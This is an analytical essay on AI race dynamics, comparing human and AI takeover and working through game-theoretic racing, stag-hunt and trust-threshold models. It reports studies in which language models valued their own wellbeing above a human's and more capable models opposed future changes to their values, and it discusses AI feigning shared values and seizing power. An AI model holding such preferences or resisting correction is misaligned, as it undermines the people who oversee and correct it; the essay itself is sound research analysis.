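Barnett thinks that people are mostly selfish and that writers on AI overrate the difference between humans and AIs. He expects AIs trained on human data to largely share our social and moral concepts, even if they don't share our preferences. After dozens of hours testing GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, he judged it more ethical and law-abiding than a large fraction of people, including in strange thought experiments that were unlikely to be in its training data. He also sees little reason in principle to prefer human control of the future.

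In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Barnett said his point about the benefits of population growth also applied to AIs. He doubted that he would be better off among 8 billion humans than among 80 billion agents of human ability, 90% of them AIs. He made exceptions for AIs that were warlike, were not integrated into our culture, or naturally formed a coalition against humans.

Those exceptions cover much of what people fear from an uncontrolled AI. Barnett expects AIs that don't share our values to get jobs, acquire legal rights and trade with us, because he doubts any one of them will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments. If he is right, a catastrophe is unlikely. But a developer comparing a catastrophe with a rival's win has to assume an AI has already taken power, and that AI would have no more need for trading partners than a victorious developer would.

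According to Carlsmith, the economist Robin Hanson accuses writers on AI risk of treating AIs as alien and of wanting too much control over the values that will steer the future. These writers say that AIs can't be trusted with the future because their values will be too different from ours. Hanson replies that the values of future humans will, by default, also be very different from ours.

If Hanson is right, a developer that wins the race may still not get the future it wants, because its descendants may not want it. This makes a victory by a rival or an AI look less bad, since the distant future might be about equally strange whoever wins. The outcomes would then differ mainly in what happens to people alive today and to their children. An AI that kills everyone would still be far worse for them than most human winners.

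### What tests of AI models have found

Until recently, this debate relied almost entirely on thought experiments. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what AIs value by having 23 large language models, AIs that learn from huge amounts of text, choose between pairs of outcomes. There were 500 outcomes in all, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and looked for a scoring of the outcomes that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

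P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. If x and y have the same average utility, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as x pulls ahead.

A model that answered at random would not fit such a scoring. Larger models fitted it better. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. The utilities of larger models were also more similar to each other, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option to which they assigned the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

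Reassuringly, more capable models generally assigned lower utility to gaining power by coercion, although there were exceptions. Other results were worrying. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives that the OpenAI model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were more opposed to future changes in their values, which is a bad sign for correcting an AI's goals later.

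A person who would sacrifice ten foreigners to save one compatriot would be a bad choice for ruler of the world, but would still care about lives. GPT-4o's choices also concerned things people care about, unlike the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It seems to give those things the wrong weights, but no human value is obviously missing.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the exact weights vary with the task a model is doing. It used more than 1.2 million choices from five models, made either with no task or while writing something such as a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates between them shifted by a median factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of ten lives to one into about four to one or 25 to one. GPT-4o was not among the five models, so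 this doesn't correct the earlier figure, but it is a good reason not to treat such figures as fixed.

Stated preferences also may not affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking predicted each model's remaining choices with 94% average accuracy. But the study reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour, so consistent answers don't yet prove that an AI has a goal it would act on if it had power.

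*Do LLMs Have Values* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of the distance between models' values and people's. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents, using Schwartz's ten types of values. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484 on their scale, and most of the models were further than that from even the country they most resembled. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country did. Zhang and colleagues describe the models' shared values as a narrow, idealised core at the edge of human values.

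By this measure, premise 1 is literally true of most current models, since people in different countries are closer to each other than to the models. But national averages hide most of the variety among people. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the respondents into five types and gave each type and model a second distance score. The rarest type, about a tenth of the respondents, scored 0.69. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.5. Some models may therefore be no more unusual than a fair number of people, though others are clearly more unusual. A distant model isn't necessarily dangerous, since it could be far from every country because it is more tolerant than any of them.

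Together, these studies suggest that an AI built like today's is less likely to want something as alien as paperclips. They are weaker evidence about an uncontrolled AI, because every model in them had gone through training intended to make it agreeable, and an uncontrolled AI is one for which such training has failed. An AI that was only pretending to share human values would also give agreeable answers. The results would be more informative if researchers could compare them with the values of models whose training had failed in a way that led to a takeover, but there has been no such model to study.

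### Takeover by a person or by an AI

It might still be possible to work out what sort of AI, and what sort of person, would take power. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, first compares the average AI with the average person. Davidson expects future AIs to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers can monitor an AI constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour.

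But neither an average person nor an average AI would seize power, so Davidson compares those that would. Both are worse than their averages, and the drop may be larger for AI because we know much less about what AIs will value. Suppose we score agents by how good a future they would create, and people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, while AIs average 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If the scores follow bell curves and only agents below 30 seize power, the average human usurper scores about 26 and the average AI usurper about 14. The AI usurpers score lower, even though AIs have the higher overall average, because the wider spread of AI scores puts more of them at the very bottom.

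Davidson doesn't think this settles the matter, because whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for law and other people's freedom than on its long-term goals. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, but they might still have succeeded in giving it fairly good values. A human who seized power would probably be self-obsessed and might be vengeful or sadistic, which an AI with alien goals would have no reason to be. On the other hand, future AIs may learn mostly from automated tasks such as coding, which reward drives like making steady progress or finishing on time. An AI ruled by such drives could waste much of the future. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though Forethought calls the piece a rough note.

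Many readers disagreed. In the comments under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought Davidson would be right if AI were easy to align with human values but wrong if it were hard, and that an AI takeover would be evidence that it was hard. Another pointed out that AIs trained by reward often learn the wrong goal, such as looking for rulers in medical images instead of tumours. The same commenter argued that a victorious AI would be much more likely than a person to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants that.

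Someone replied that no person has ever had enough power for us to know what they would do with it. Past conquerors needed other people, while a conqueror with superintelligent AI could replace them with machines. The first commenter thought that most of what people want, beyond food and safety, involves other people, even if they only want to be feared. They also saw a great difference between tyranny and extinction, because a tyranny might one day end. This seems to be their strongest point. It holds even if the ruler is unkind, as long as the ruler keeps some people around and doesn't make the tyranny permanent.

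Herd is far more optimistic about human rulers. Herd thinks tyrants have mostly been cruel because they were afraid, greedy or badly informed, and that someone with a loyal superintelligence would have no need to be any of these. Leopold II of Belgium, for example, brutalised the Congo for its rubber, which such a ruler could get without forced labour. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one person at 90–99%, and the chance that those most likely to gain control would bring about something truly horrible at 1–10%, but acknowledges that these are guesses. One commenter objected that moral progress often comes from hardship, and asked what would become of a three-year-old who got everything they asked for. Another noted that many people today are already safe and still worry constantly about what others think of them.

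Davidson worries that seizing power selects for ruthless people. That selection should be weaker among rival AI developers, because a company or government that builds a controlled AI first hasn't necessarily seized power and may still answer to a board, a court or voters. But the winner could seize power later.

### Which rival to compare

Premise 1 has to hold for the worst rival with a real chance of winning, rather than for the average human, who isn't in the race. When a developer slows down, its chance of winning goes to whoever is close behind, which may well be the least careful developer. If a developer could accept a win by any of four rivals but dreads a win by the fifth, knowing that most people are decent won't persuade it to let the fifth catch up.

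How bad that rival might be matters more than how good it will probably be. Suppose a developer scores its own win at 100, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's win at 80 if the rival is decent or −200 if it is sadistic. If the chance of sadism is 1%, Herd's lower figure, the rival's win averages 0.99 × 80 − 0.01 × 200 ≈ 77. In the careful-and-hasty example, that is just high enough that the developer should be careful whatever the rival does. If the chance is 10%, the average falls to 52, and the developer should be careful only if it expects the rival to be careful too.

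The argument that shared values help developers coordinate is weaker if an uncontrolled AI's goals would be closer to human values, because rivals then have less reason to hold back for fear of it. Suppose a developer values its own win at 100, a rival's win at 60 and extinction at 0. If the uncontrolled AI would instead keep people alive in some comfort, which the developer values at 40, the rival's win is only a third of the way from the AI's takeover to the developer's own win. On a scale where the takeover is 0 and the developer's own win is 100, the rival's win is now worth 33, and both developers in the example would be hasty.

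Premise 1 is therefore most convincing when the AI would kill everyone and the worst plausible rival would let most people live. Those conditions probably hold in many races between companies under the same government, and in some between states. They don't hold when a rival might use a superintelligence to torment their enemies, which an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to do.

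## Enmity between developers in the 2013 racing model

A developer that fears its rivals will accept more risk to beat them. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues tried to work out how much more, using a short model of an AI race that several later models build on.

The model represents a developer's feelings about its rivals with one number, enmity (e). Enmity is the developer's loss if a rival wins divided by its loss in a catastrophe, with both losses measured relative to winning itself. The developer that valued its own win at 100, a rival's win at 60 and extinction at 0 had an enmity of 40/100, or 0.4. When the catastrophe was instead life under the uncontrolled AI, which the developer valued at 40, its enmity rose to 40/60, or 0.67, even though it still valued a rival's win at 60.

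So enmity measures more than ill will. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that it can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology would give the winner a great advantage. Even bitter rivals should have low enmity in a race to build the next fighter jet, since coming second would do them little harm. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the winner's advantage and the harm from an uncontrolled AI separately. In the 2013 model's terms, enmity (e) is the winner's advantage divided by one plus that harm. If the winner takes everything (an advantage of 1), raising the harm from 1 to 9 lowers enmity from 0.5 to 0.1. Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore lowers enmity just as greater liking for the rival does, so low enmity doesn't prove that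 developers share values.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the model, n developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The developer with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. It keeps control of its AI with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe. A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins, 1 − e if a rival wins and 0 if there is a catastrophe.

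µ measures how much skill matters compared with carelessness. A developer that drops all precautions gains one point. If µ is 0.5, the best possible developer leads the worst by only half a point, so almost any developer can win by being careless enough. If µ is 10, carelessness seldom decides the race. Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher µ always lowers the risk, and that developers take no precautions when µ is close to 0.

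In the first case, no developer knows any developer's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because the researchers knew what people and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

All the developers are then in the same situation, so we can look for a single safety level s that none of them would want to depart from alone. Suppose one developer cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

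The cut makes it more likely to win. With two developers, it now overtakes a rival that was ahead by less than ε, and because capabilities are spread evenly over a range of µ, the chance of this is about ε/µ. (The chance is the same with more developers.) Winning is worth s to it, since it keeps control with probability s, while a win by an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so

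benefit of the cut = (ε/µ) × se.

But the developer might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a catastrophe more likely by ε for nothing:

cost of the cut = ε/n.

At the Nash equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ/(en) is greater than 1.

The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − s. The benefit of a cut in s grows with s, because winning is worth little if the AI will probably escape control. If all developers start out very careful, each therefore gains by cutting s a little, and they keep cutting until s reaches µ/(en). If they all start below that level, each gains by taking more care.

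With two developers and µ = 0.5, developers who consider a rival's win as bad as a catastrophe (e = 1) choose a safety level of s = 0.25, so the risk of catastrophe is 75%. At e = 0.5 they choose s = 0.5, and at e = 0.25 they choose total safety. Developers can therefore care somewhat about who wins and still choose total safety, as long as the extra chance of winning isn't worth the danger to them.

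### When developers know more

Now let each developer know its own capability, x, but nobody else's. A strong developer expects to win without taking risks, and a weak one expects to lose unless it takes them, so safety will depend on x. With two developers, one with capability x wins with probability x/µ, so a cut of ε costs it ε × x/µ. The benefit of a cut is at least twice as large as before at any given level of safety. If stronger developers take more care, they throw away part of their lead, which leaves everyone's scores closer together and lets a small cut overtake more rivals. Writing s′ for the rate at which safety rises with capability, the benefit is (ε/µ) × se/(1 − s′). Setting this equal to the cost gives se = x(1 − s′), and the solution is

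s = x/(1 + e), again capped at 1.

For n developers, the term 1 + e becomes 1 + e(n − 1). The stronger of two developers wins, and its capability averages two thirds of µ. With µ = 0.5, the winner's safety averages 0.333/(1 + e). At e = 1, this is about 0.17, so the risk is about 83%.

The third case is the one in which everybody knows everybody's capability. Here only the two strongest developers matter. Let the gap between them be Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to go down to s − Δ, which is then what its win would be worth. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It is indifferent between the two when s − Δ = s(1 − e), so the leader can afford

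s = Δ/e, again capped at 1.

If the leader took more care than this, the runner-up would benefit from cutting corners on safety to overtake it. The race is therefore safe when the gap between them is wide, and becomes more dangerous as it narrows.

The table shows the risk of a catastrophe for two developers with µ = 0.5.

| Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
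|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 19% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 67% | 0% |

Lowering enmity reduces the risk in every column, eventually to zero, which supports the claim that shared values help. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it is worth building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses the same model to examine whether firms could lower their enmity by promising to share profits.

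But how much friendliness helps depends heavily on what developers know about each other's capabilities and their own. Lowering e from 1 to 0.25 removes all of the risk when developers know no one's capability, even their own, and half of it when they know everyone's. When each developer knows only its own capability, the same change lowers the risk by 10 percentage points.

### Why friendly rivals can still be careless

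The middle column is odd because the risk in this example tends to 67%, rather than to 0, as e approaches 0 in the paper's formula. Developers who hardly mind who wins would therefore still probably destroy the world, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

The reason is that a developer that takes more care on its own may let a less careful one win. With e close to 0, a developer's safety roughly equals its capability, so every developer's score, which is its capability minus its safety, is close to 0. Suppose a developer has a capability of 0.4 and therefore a safety of about 0.4. Four times in five its rival is weaker, and it wins. Otherwise it loses to a stronger rival, whose safety averages 0.45. Overall, the winner keeps control of its AI about 41% of the time. If the developer raised its safety to 0.6, its score would fall to −0.2 and it would always lose. The rival would then win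 whatever its capability, with an average safety of only 0.25, so the developer's extra care would make a catastrophe more likely.

This explains why no developer leaves the bad equilibrium on its own, but not how such friendly developers got into it. The process starts with the weakest developers. A developer with a capability of 0 never wins unless it is less careful than everybody else, so it loses nothing by being careless, and even slight enmity makes it cut its precautions. A slightly stronger developer must then cut its own to stay ahead, and so on up the scale of capability.

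I would not take the 67% as a forecast for friendly developers, and there are reasons in the mathematics itself to doubt it.

This result depends on developers following a long chain of reasoning about tiny gains. If two developers with an enmity of 0.01 both started from total safety, only one with a capability below 0.01 would gain anything by reducing safety. That describes 2% of developers, and even the weakest would gain almost nothing. Real developers might never start reducing safety. If they were completely indifferent to who won, total safety by every developer would also be an equilibrium.

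The result also depends on the race involving no luck. In the 2013 model, the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the lower score win sometimes, and use a number m to set how decisive a lead is. A developer with a 0.1-point lead wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 73% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, their model becomes the 2013 model. With luck included, they find that safety rises to 1 as enmity falls to 0, even when each developer knows only its own capability. This makes sense because a weak developer that might win by luck has something to lose by being careless. If there is very little luck, though, enmity presumably has to be very close to 0 before luck makes much difference to safety.

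The 67% is also specific to µ = 0.5. If skill counts for more, with µ = 2, the same limit is about 8%.

### Whether rivals should know how they compare

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues most. In their model, the risk is always lowest when developers know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on enmity and µ. At e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 33% if they know only their own and 42% if they know everyone's. When developers know only their own capabilities, the winner is careless only if all of them are weak, which becomes rare as µ grows. When they know everyone's, the winner is careless whenever the top two are close in capability, which remains fairly common.

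Between friendly rivals, by contrast, sharing information usually reduces the risk. In the table, two developers with an enmity of 0.25 cut the risk from 73% to 42% by sharing their progress. A developer that learns it is well behind can stop taking risks, and one that learns it is well ahead can be careful without losing its lead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing where both enmity and µ are low and more secrecy where they are higher, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

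Luck also affects whether open knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it was only when m was above about 6. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. The case shows that a state may rush because it wrongly thinks it is losing, but missile numbers measure speed and are weak evidence of how many precautions anyone skipped.

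AI developers today are probably between the last two columns of the table, because they can test each other's released models but not the unreleased ones.

### More than two developers

Adding developers usually makes the race less safe. When no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own, safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of developers, so doubling the number cancels the benefit of halving their enmity. With µ = 0.5, two developers take total care if their enmity is 0.25 or less, but five do so only if it is 0.1 or less. Developers in a crowded race therefore need closer values to reach the same level of safety.

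However, adding developers can make the race safer when each developer knows only its own capability. Only weak developers take great risks in that case, and the strongest developer is less likely to be weak when there are more of them. At µ = 0.5, a race between five developers is safer than a race between two if enmity is below about 0.09.

In the 2013 model, each new developer brings its own capability, as if talent and computers were unlimited. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when firms have to divide resources between speed and safety, all of them race once their number exceeds a critical level, even though each expects to be worse off if powerful AI arrives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts the pool towards speed. This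 supports Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion that developers should merge where they can.

### How the results change with the assumptions

The percentages in the table are so high partly because a developer with no precautions is certain to cause a catastrophe. If total carelessness carried a risk of only 20%, the maximum risk would be lower, but developers would take less care. Weighing benefit and cost in the same way, two developers who know nothing about capabilities, with µ = 0.5, would take total care only if their enmity were 0.05 or less, and no care at all once it exceeded about 0.06. At an enmity of 0.1, the risk would be the full 20%, whereas it was 0 when carelessness meant certain disaster. Friendly developers are careful because they fear a catastrophe, so the less dangerous they think AI is, the lower their enmity has to be for them to take total care.

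The 2013 model also gives every developer the same enmity. If instead one of two developers has an enmity of 0.25 and the other an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, their best choices are safety levels of 0.52 and 0.42 respectively. The developer with higher enmity wins about two races in three, and the risk is 55%, compared with 75% if both had an enmity of 1 and 0 if both had an enmity of 0.25. Lower enmity on one side therefore reduces the risk, partly because the more hostile developer can choose slightly more safety when its rival isn't rushing, but it helps far less than lower enmity on both sides.

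When capabilities are public, the leader's safety doesn't depend on its own enmity, so a benevolent leader may behave as recklessly as a hateful one. Its safety is Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the leader and the runner-up, and e is the runner-up's enmity, because the runner-up must decide whether to cut corners and overtake. With a gap of 0.2, a leader can choose a safety of 0.8 if the runner-up's enmity is 0.25, but only 0.2 if it is 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that a democracy takes less care when it races against a state that minds a disaster less than others do. They suspect that autocracies are like this, citing evidence that democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war.

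Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would mean preferring a catastrophe to a rival's win. The sadistic rival in the earlier example, whose win scored −200, would inspire an enmity of 3. In the formula for developers who know nothing, that raises the risk from 75% to 92%. More importantly, each developer would now want its rival's precautions to fail. It would have no reason to share safety research and some reason to sabotage its rival's, though the model allows neither.

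Another simplification is that only the winner's precautions count. A losing developer might still cause a catastrophe while testing its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count too and find that everyone then takes less care, because each developer bears the full burden of its own precautions while its rival gets part of the benefit. The drop is smaller when enmity is low, because developers then hardly mind making a rival's victory safer. If winner and loser contribute equally to safety and no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own, counting the loser's safety halves the level of care at e = 1 but reduces it by only 5% at e = 0.1.

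All these developers choose once and never find out how the others respond. Roussel and colleagues, whose model has the same limitation, acknowledge that a sequence of moves would be more realistic. People seem to react to each other when they can. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, which resembles the way Armstrong and colleagues imagined developers gradually cutting precautions. This finding was exploratory, and an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it, so the experiment can't show how people would behave if they shared the risk of catastrophe.

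Some of the 2013 results can also reverse when the race is modeled over time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a longer race in which states may wait until they understand a technology better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this work, a wide gap between rivals made the race safer when enmity was low but more dangerous when it was high. In the 2013 model, a wide gap is always safer. Secrecy also looks worse over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep up pacing.

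In the 2013 model, somebody always builds the AI. A developer can take more care, but it can't agree with its rivals to wait. At e = 1, two developers who know nothing about capabilities each have an expected payoff of 0.125, on a scale where winning safely is 1 and a catastrophe is 0. They might both prefer to stop if each could trust the other to do the same.

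## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt, and how much trust a pause needs

Once developers can choose not to build the AI at all, whether they would keep an agreement to stop depends on which of two standard games they are playing. In both games, the two sides would rather hold back together than race. But if a developer is sure that its rival will hold back, it wants to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma and to hold back too in a stag hunt.

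Grace showed how the danger of AI can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons might reduce a side's payoff by 1 unit, and a side that builds alone might take 10 units from the other. With dangerous AI, if either side builds, there might also be a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 units and neither takes anything from the other. The table gives A's expected payoff, then B's.

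| A's choice | B's choice | Arms race (prisoner's dilemma) | With a 50% chance of disaster (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Build | Pause | 9, −10 | −1, −10 |
| Pause | Build | −10, 9 | −10, −1 |
| Build | Build | −1, −1 | −6, −6 |

In the arms race, A does better by building whatever B does (9 against 0 if B pauses, −1 against −10 if B builds). The same is true for B, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. In the second game, A still does better by building if B builds (−6 against −10), but does better by pausing if B pauses (0 against −1). There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one where both build and one where both pause, and both sides prefer the second. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

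With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 45% and a stag hunt if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither side wants to build even if the other does. Grace compares AI that is clearly bad for whoever builds it to sand. The world doesn't need a treaty against eating sand, because hardly anyone would gain from eating it.

Many people who write about the AI race assume that it is a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from one between the United States and China, in which they end up sabotaging each other although cooperation would bring the most growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race to superintelligence, because each side would be too tempted to break the agreement and too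 afraid that the other would.

### When a mutual pause is stable

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out when that assumption is right. If both developers pause, each gets 0. If one builds alone, it keeps control of its AI with probability 1 − q. It then gets W, the payoff from winning, and the other gets L, the payoff from a rival's win. With probability q it loses control, and both get D, the negative payoff from a catastrophe. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first AI affects the payoffs.

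| A's choice | B's choice | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0 |
| Build | Pause | (1 − q)W + qD |
| Pause | Build | (1 − q)L + qD |
| Build | Build | (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD |

A mutual pause is stable if A would lose by building while B pauses, which means that (1 − q)W + qD is less than 0. Solving for q gives the threshold

q* = W/(W − D).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1, D = −9), the threshold is 1/10, so a mutual pause is stable whenever developers put the chance of losing control above 10%. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

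The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". He reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and can fire back if attacked. With AI, he argued, building and firing are the same act, and a country whose rival has secretly built a superintelligence can't retaliate. The post's answer is that the threshold reaches 50% only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. Ash's fear of losing doesn't raise the threshold, because L, the payoff from losing, isn't in the formula.

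L is missing because A is choosing between winning and a world in which nobody builds. If B is going to pause, B won't win, so it doesn't matter how A would feel about B winning. In this model, then, shared values can't make a developer keep a promise to pause that it would otherwise break. It might keep the promise if it feared a catastrophe more or had less to gain from winning. Someone who already lives well and has steeply diminishing returns may gain little from owning everything, and so have a low W, but that depends on how much they want, not on how similar they are to their rival.

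### What a friendlier rival changes

Below the threshold, L does matter. The post assumes that a rival's win is as bad as one's own win is good, so L = −1 if W = 1. L would be 0 if a milder rival's win left A as well off as if nobody had built anything, and 1 if A didn't care who won. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if both sides prefer a mutual pause to a race, which requires (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD to be negative. With D = −9, this gives the following ranges for q.

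| L | Both prefer racing to a mutual pause | Prisoner's dilemma | Mutual pause is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Never | 0 to 10% | Above 10% |
| 0 | Below 5.3% | 5.3% to 10% | Above 10% |
| 1 | Below 10% | Never | Above 10% |

Friendlier rivals are thus less likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, but that is because they no longer want the pause. Suppose q is 7%. If both developers build, each can expect −0.63 if L = −1, about −0.17 if L = 0 and 0.30 if L = 1. Bitter rivals (L = −1) would like a treaty, though each would be tempted to break it. Friendly rivals (L = 1) would turn the treaty down, since a race will probably end in a result they both like.

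*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also identifies this region and calls it a deadlock. It could arise between two AI companies whose leaders trust each other and are both excited about what AI could do. Their trust would not make anyone else safer, and a public that expects less from AI than the developers do may want a pause that neither company wants. If the public could fine or otherwise punish a company that builds alone, that would lower W and so move the threshold.

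### How much trust is enough

Above the threshold, each developer wants to pause if the other does, but it can't be sure that the other will. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B pauses. If B does pause, A is better off for having paused as well, by q|D| − (1 − q)W. If B builds, A would have done better to build, by (1 − q)(W − L)/2, because it gave up an even chance of turning B's win into its own. The two considerations balance when p equals

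t = [(1 − q)(W − L)/2] / [(1 − q)(W − L)/2 + q|D| − (1 − q)W].

This is the required trust. If p is higher than t, A should pause, and if it is lower, A should build.

When q = 20%, W = 1 and D = −9, pausing alongside B raises A's expected payoff by 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. If L = −1, pausing while B builds lowers it by 0.8, so the required trust is 0.8/1.8, or 44%. If L = 0, the loss is 0.4 and the required trust falls to 29%. If L = 1, pausing never lowers A's expected payoff, so A needs no trust.

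Required trust can also be written in terms of enmity, which is e = (W − L)/(W − D):

t = [(1 − q)e/2] / [(1 − q)e/2 + q − q*].

Even a rival that takes from the loser exactly as much as it gains (L = −1) has an enmity of only 0.2 here, because a catastrophe would be much worse than losing. An enmity of 1 would require L = −9.

| Chance of losing control (q) | e = 1 (L = −9) | e = 0.2 (L = −1) | e = 0.1 (L = 0) | e = 0 (L = 1) |
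|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 98% | 90% | 82% | 0% |
| 15% | 89% | 63% | 46% | 0% |
| 20% | 80% | 44% | 29% | 0% |
| 50% | 38% | 11% | 6% | 0% |

Shared values help most by making a pause easier to enter, though they don't make it stable. Suppose each developer knows nothing about the other's plans and puts the chance that the other will pause at 50%. At q = 15%, two rivals with an enmity of 0.2 would both build, because each would need that chance to be at least 63% before pausing, while two with an enmity of 0.1 would both pause. If each also knows that the other has little to fear from losing, it can infer that the other needs little trust to pause, which is a reason to expect it to do so.

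However, halving enmity from 0.2 to 0.1 barely reduces the trust needed when q is just above the threshold, because developers then lose so little by breaking the pause that each must still be nearly certain the other will keep it. It also makes little difference when q is very high, because fear has already removed most of the need for trust. Developers need no trust at all only if they are completely indifferent to who wins, and few rivals are likely to be that indifferent.

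Ash's point about retaliation bears on L, which is very low if a country that pauses can't defend itself against one that doesn't. In that case, shown in the first column of the table, a pause would still be stable at q = 20%, but each side would join only if it were at least 80% sure that the other would pause too.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes such a country. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will. It considers Chinese military dominance as bad as extinction, so it would build unless it was at least 90% sure that China would pause too. Suppose instead that it considered Chinese dominance only a tenth as bad as extinction, and thought China also had a 10% chance of losing control. A Chinese project would then be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1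 = 0.19 times as bad as certain extinction, and the United States should pause if it were more than about 47% sure that China would. A country can consider a rival's dominance much less bad than extinction without liking the rival. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance.

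Katzke and Futerman think that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and that inspections could therefore be far from perfect. They are right that nobody needs certainty, but their claim that required trust falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens isn't true in general. When q is 20%, moving L from −1 to 1 narrows that gap from 1.8 to 1, because a race becomes less bad, yet required trust falls from 44% to 0. Required trust depends on how much a developer loses by being the only one to pause, compared with how much it loses by being the only one to build.

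Inspections can make up for some missing goodwill. If A starts out 50% sure of B, and inspectors would discover a secret project 80% of the time, A should become about 83% sure when they find nothing. At q = 11%, that is just enough if enmity is 0.1, but if enmity is 0.2, inspectors would have to catch nearly 90% of secret projects. However, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that states often reject arms control because inspections open enough to prove compliance would also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on this research, expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, since it would need enormous data centres that are easy to see and that a country could keep apart from its military computing.

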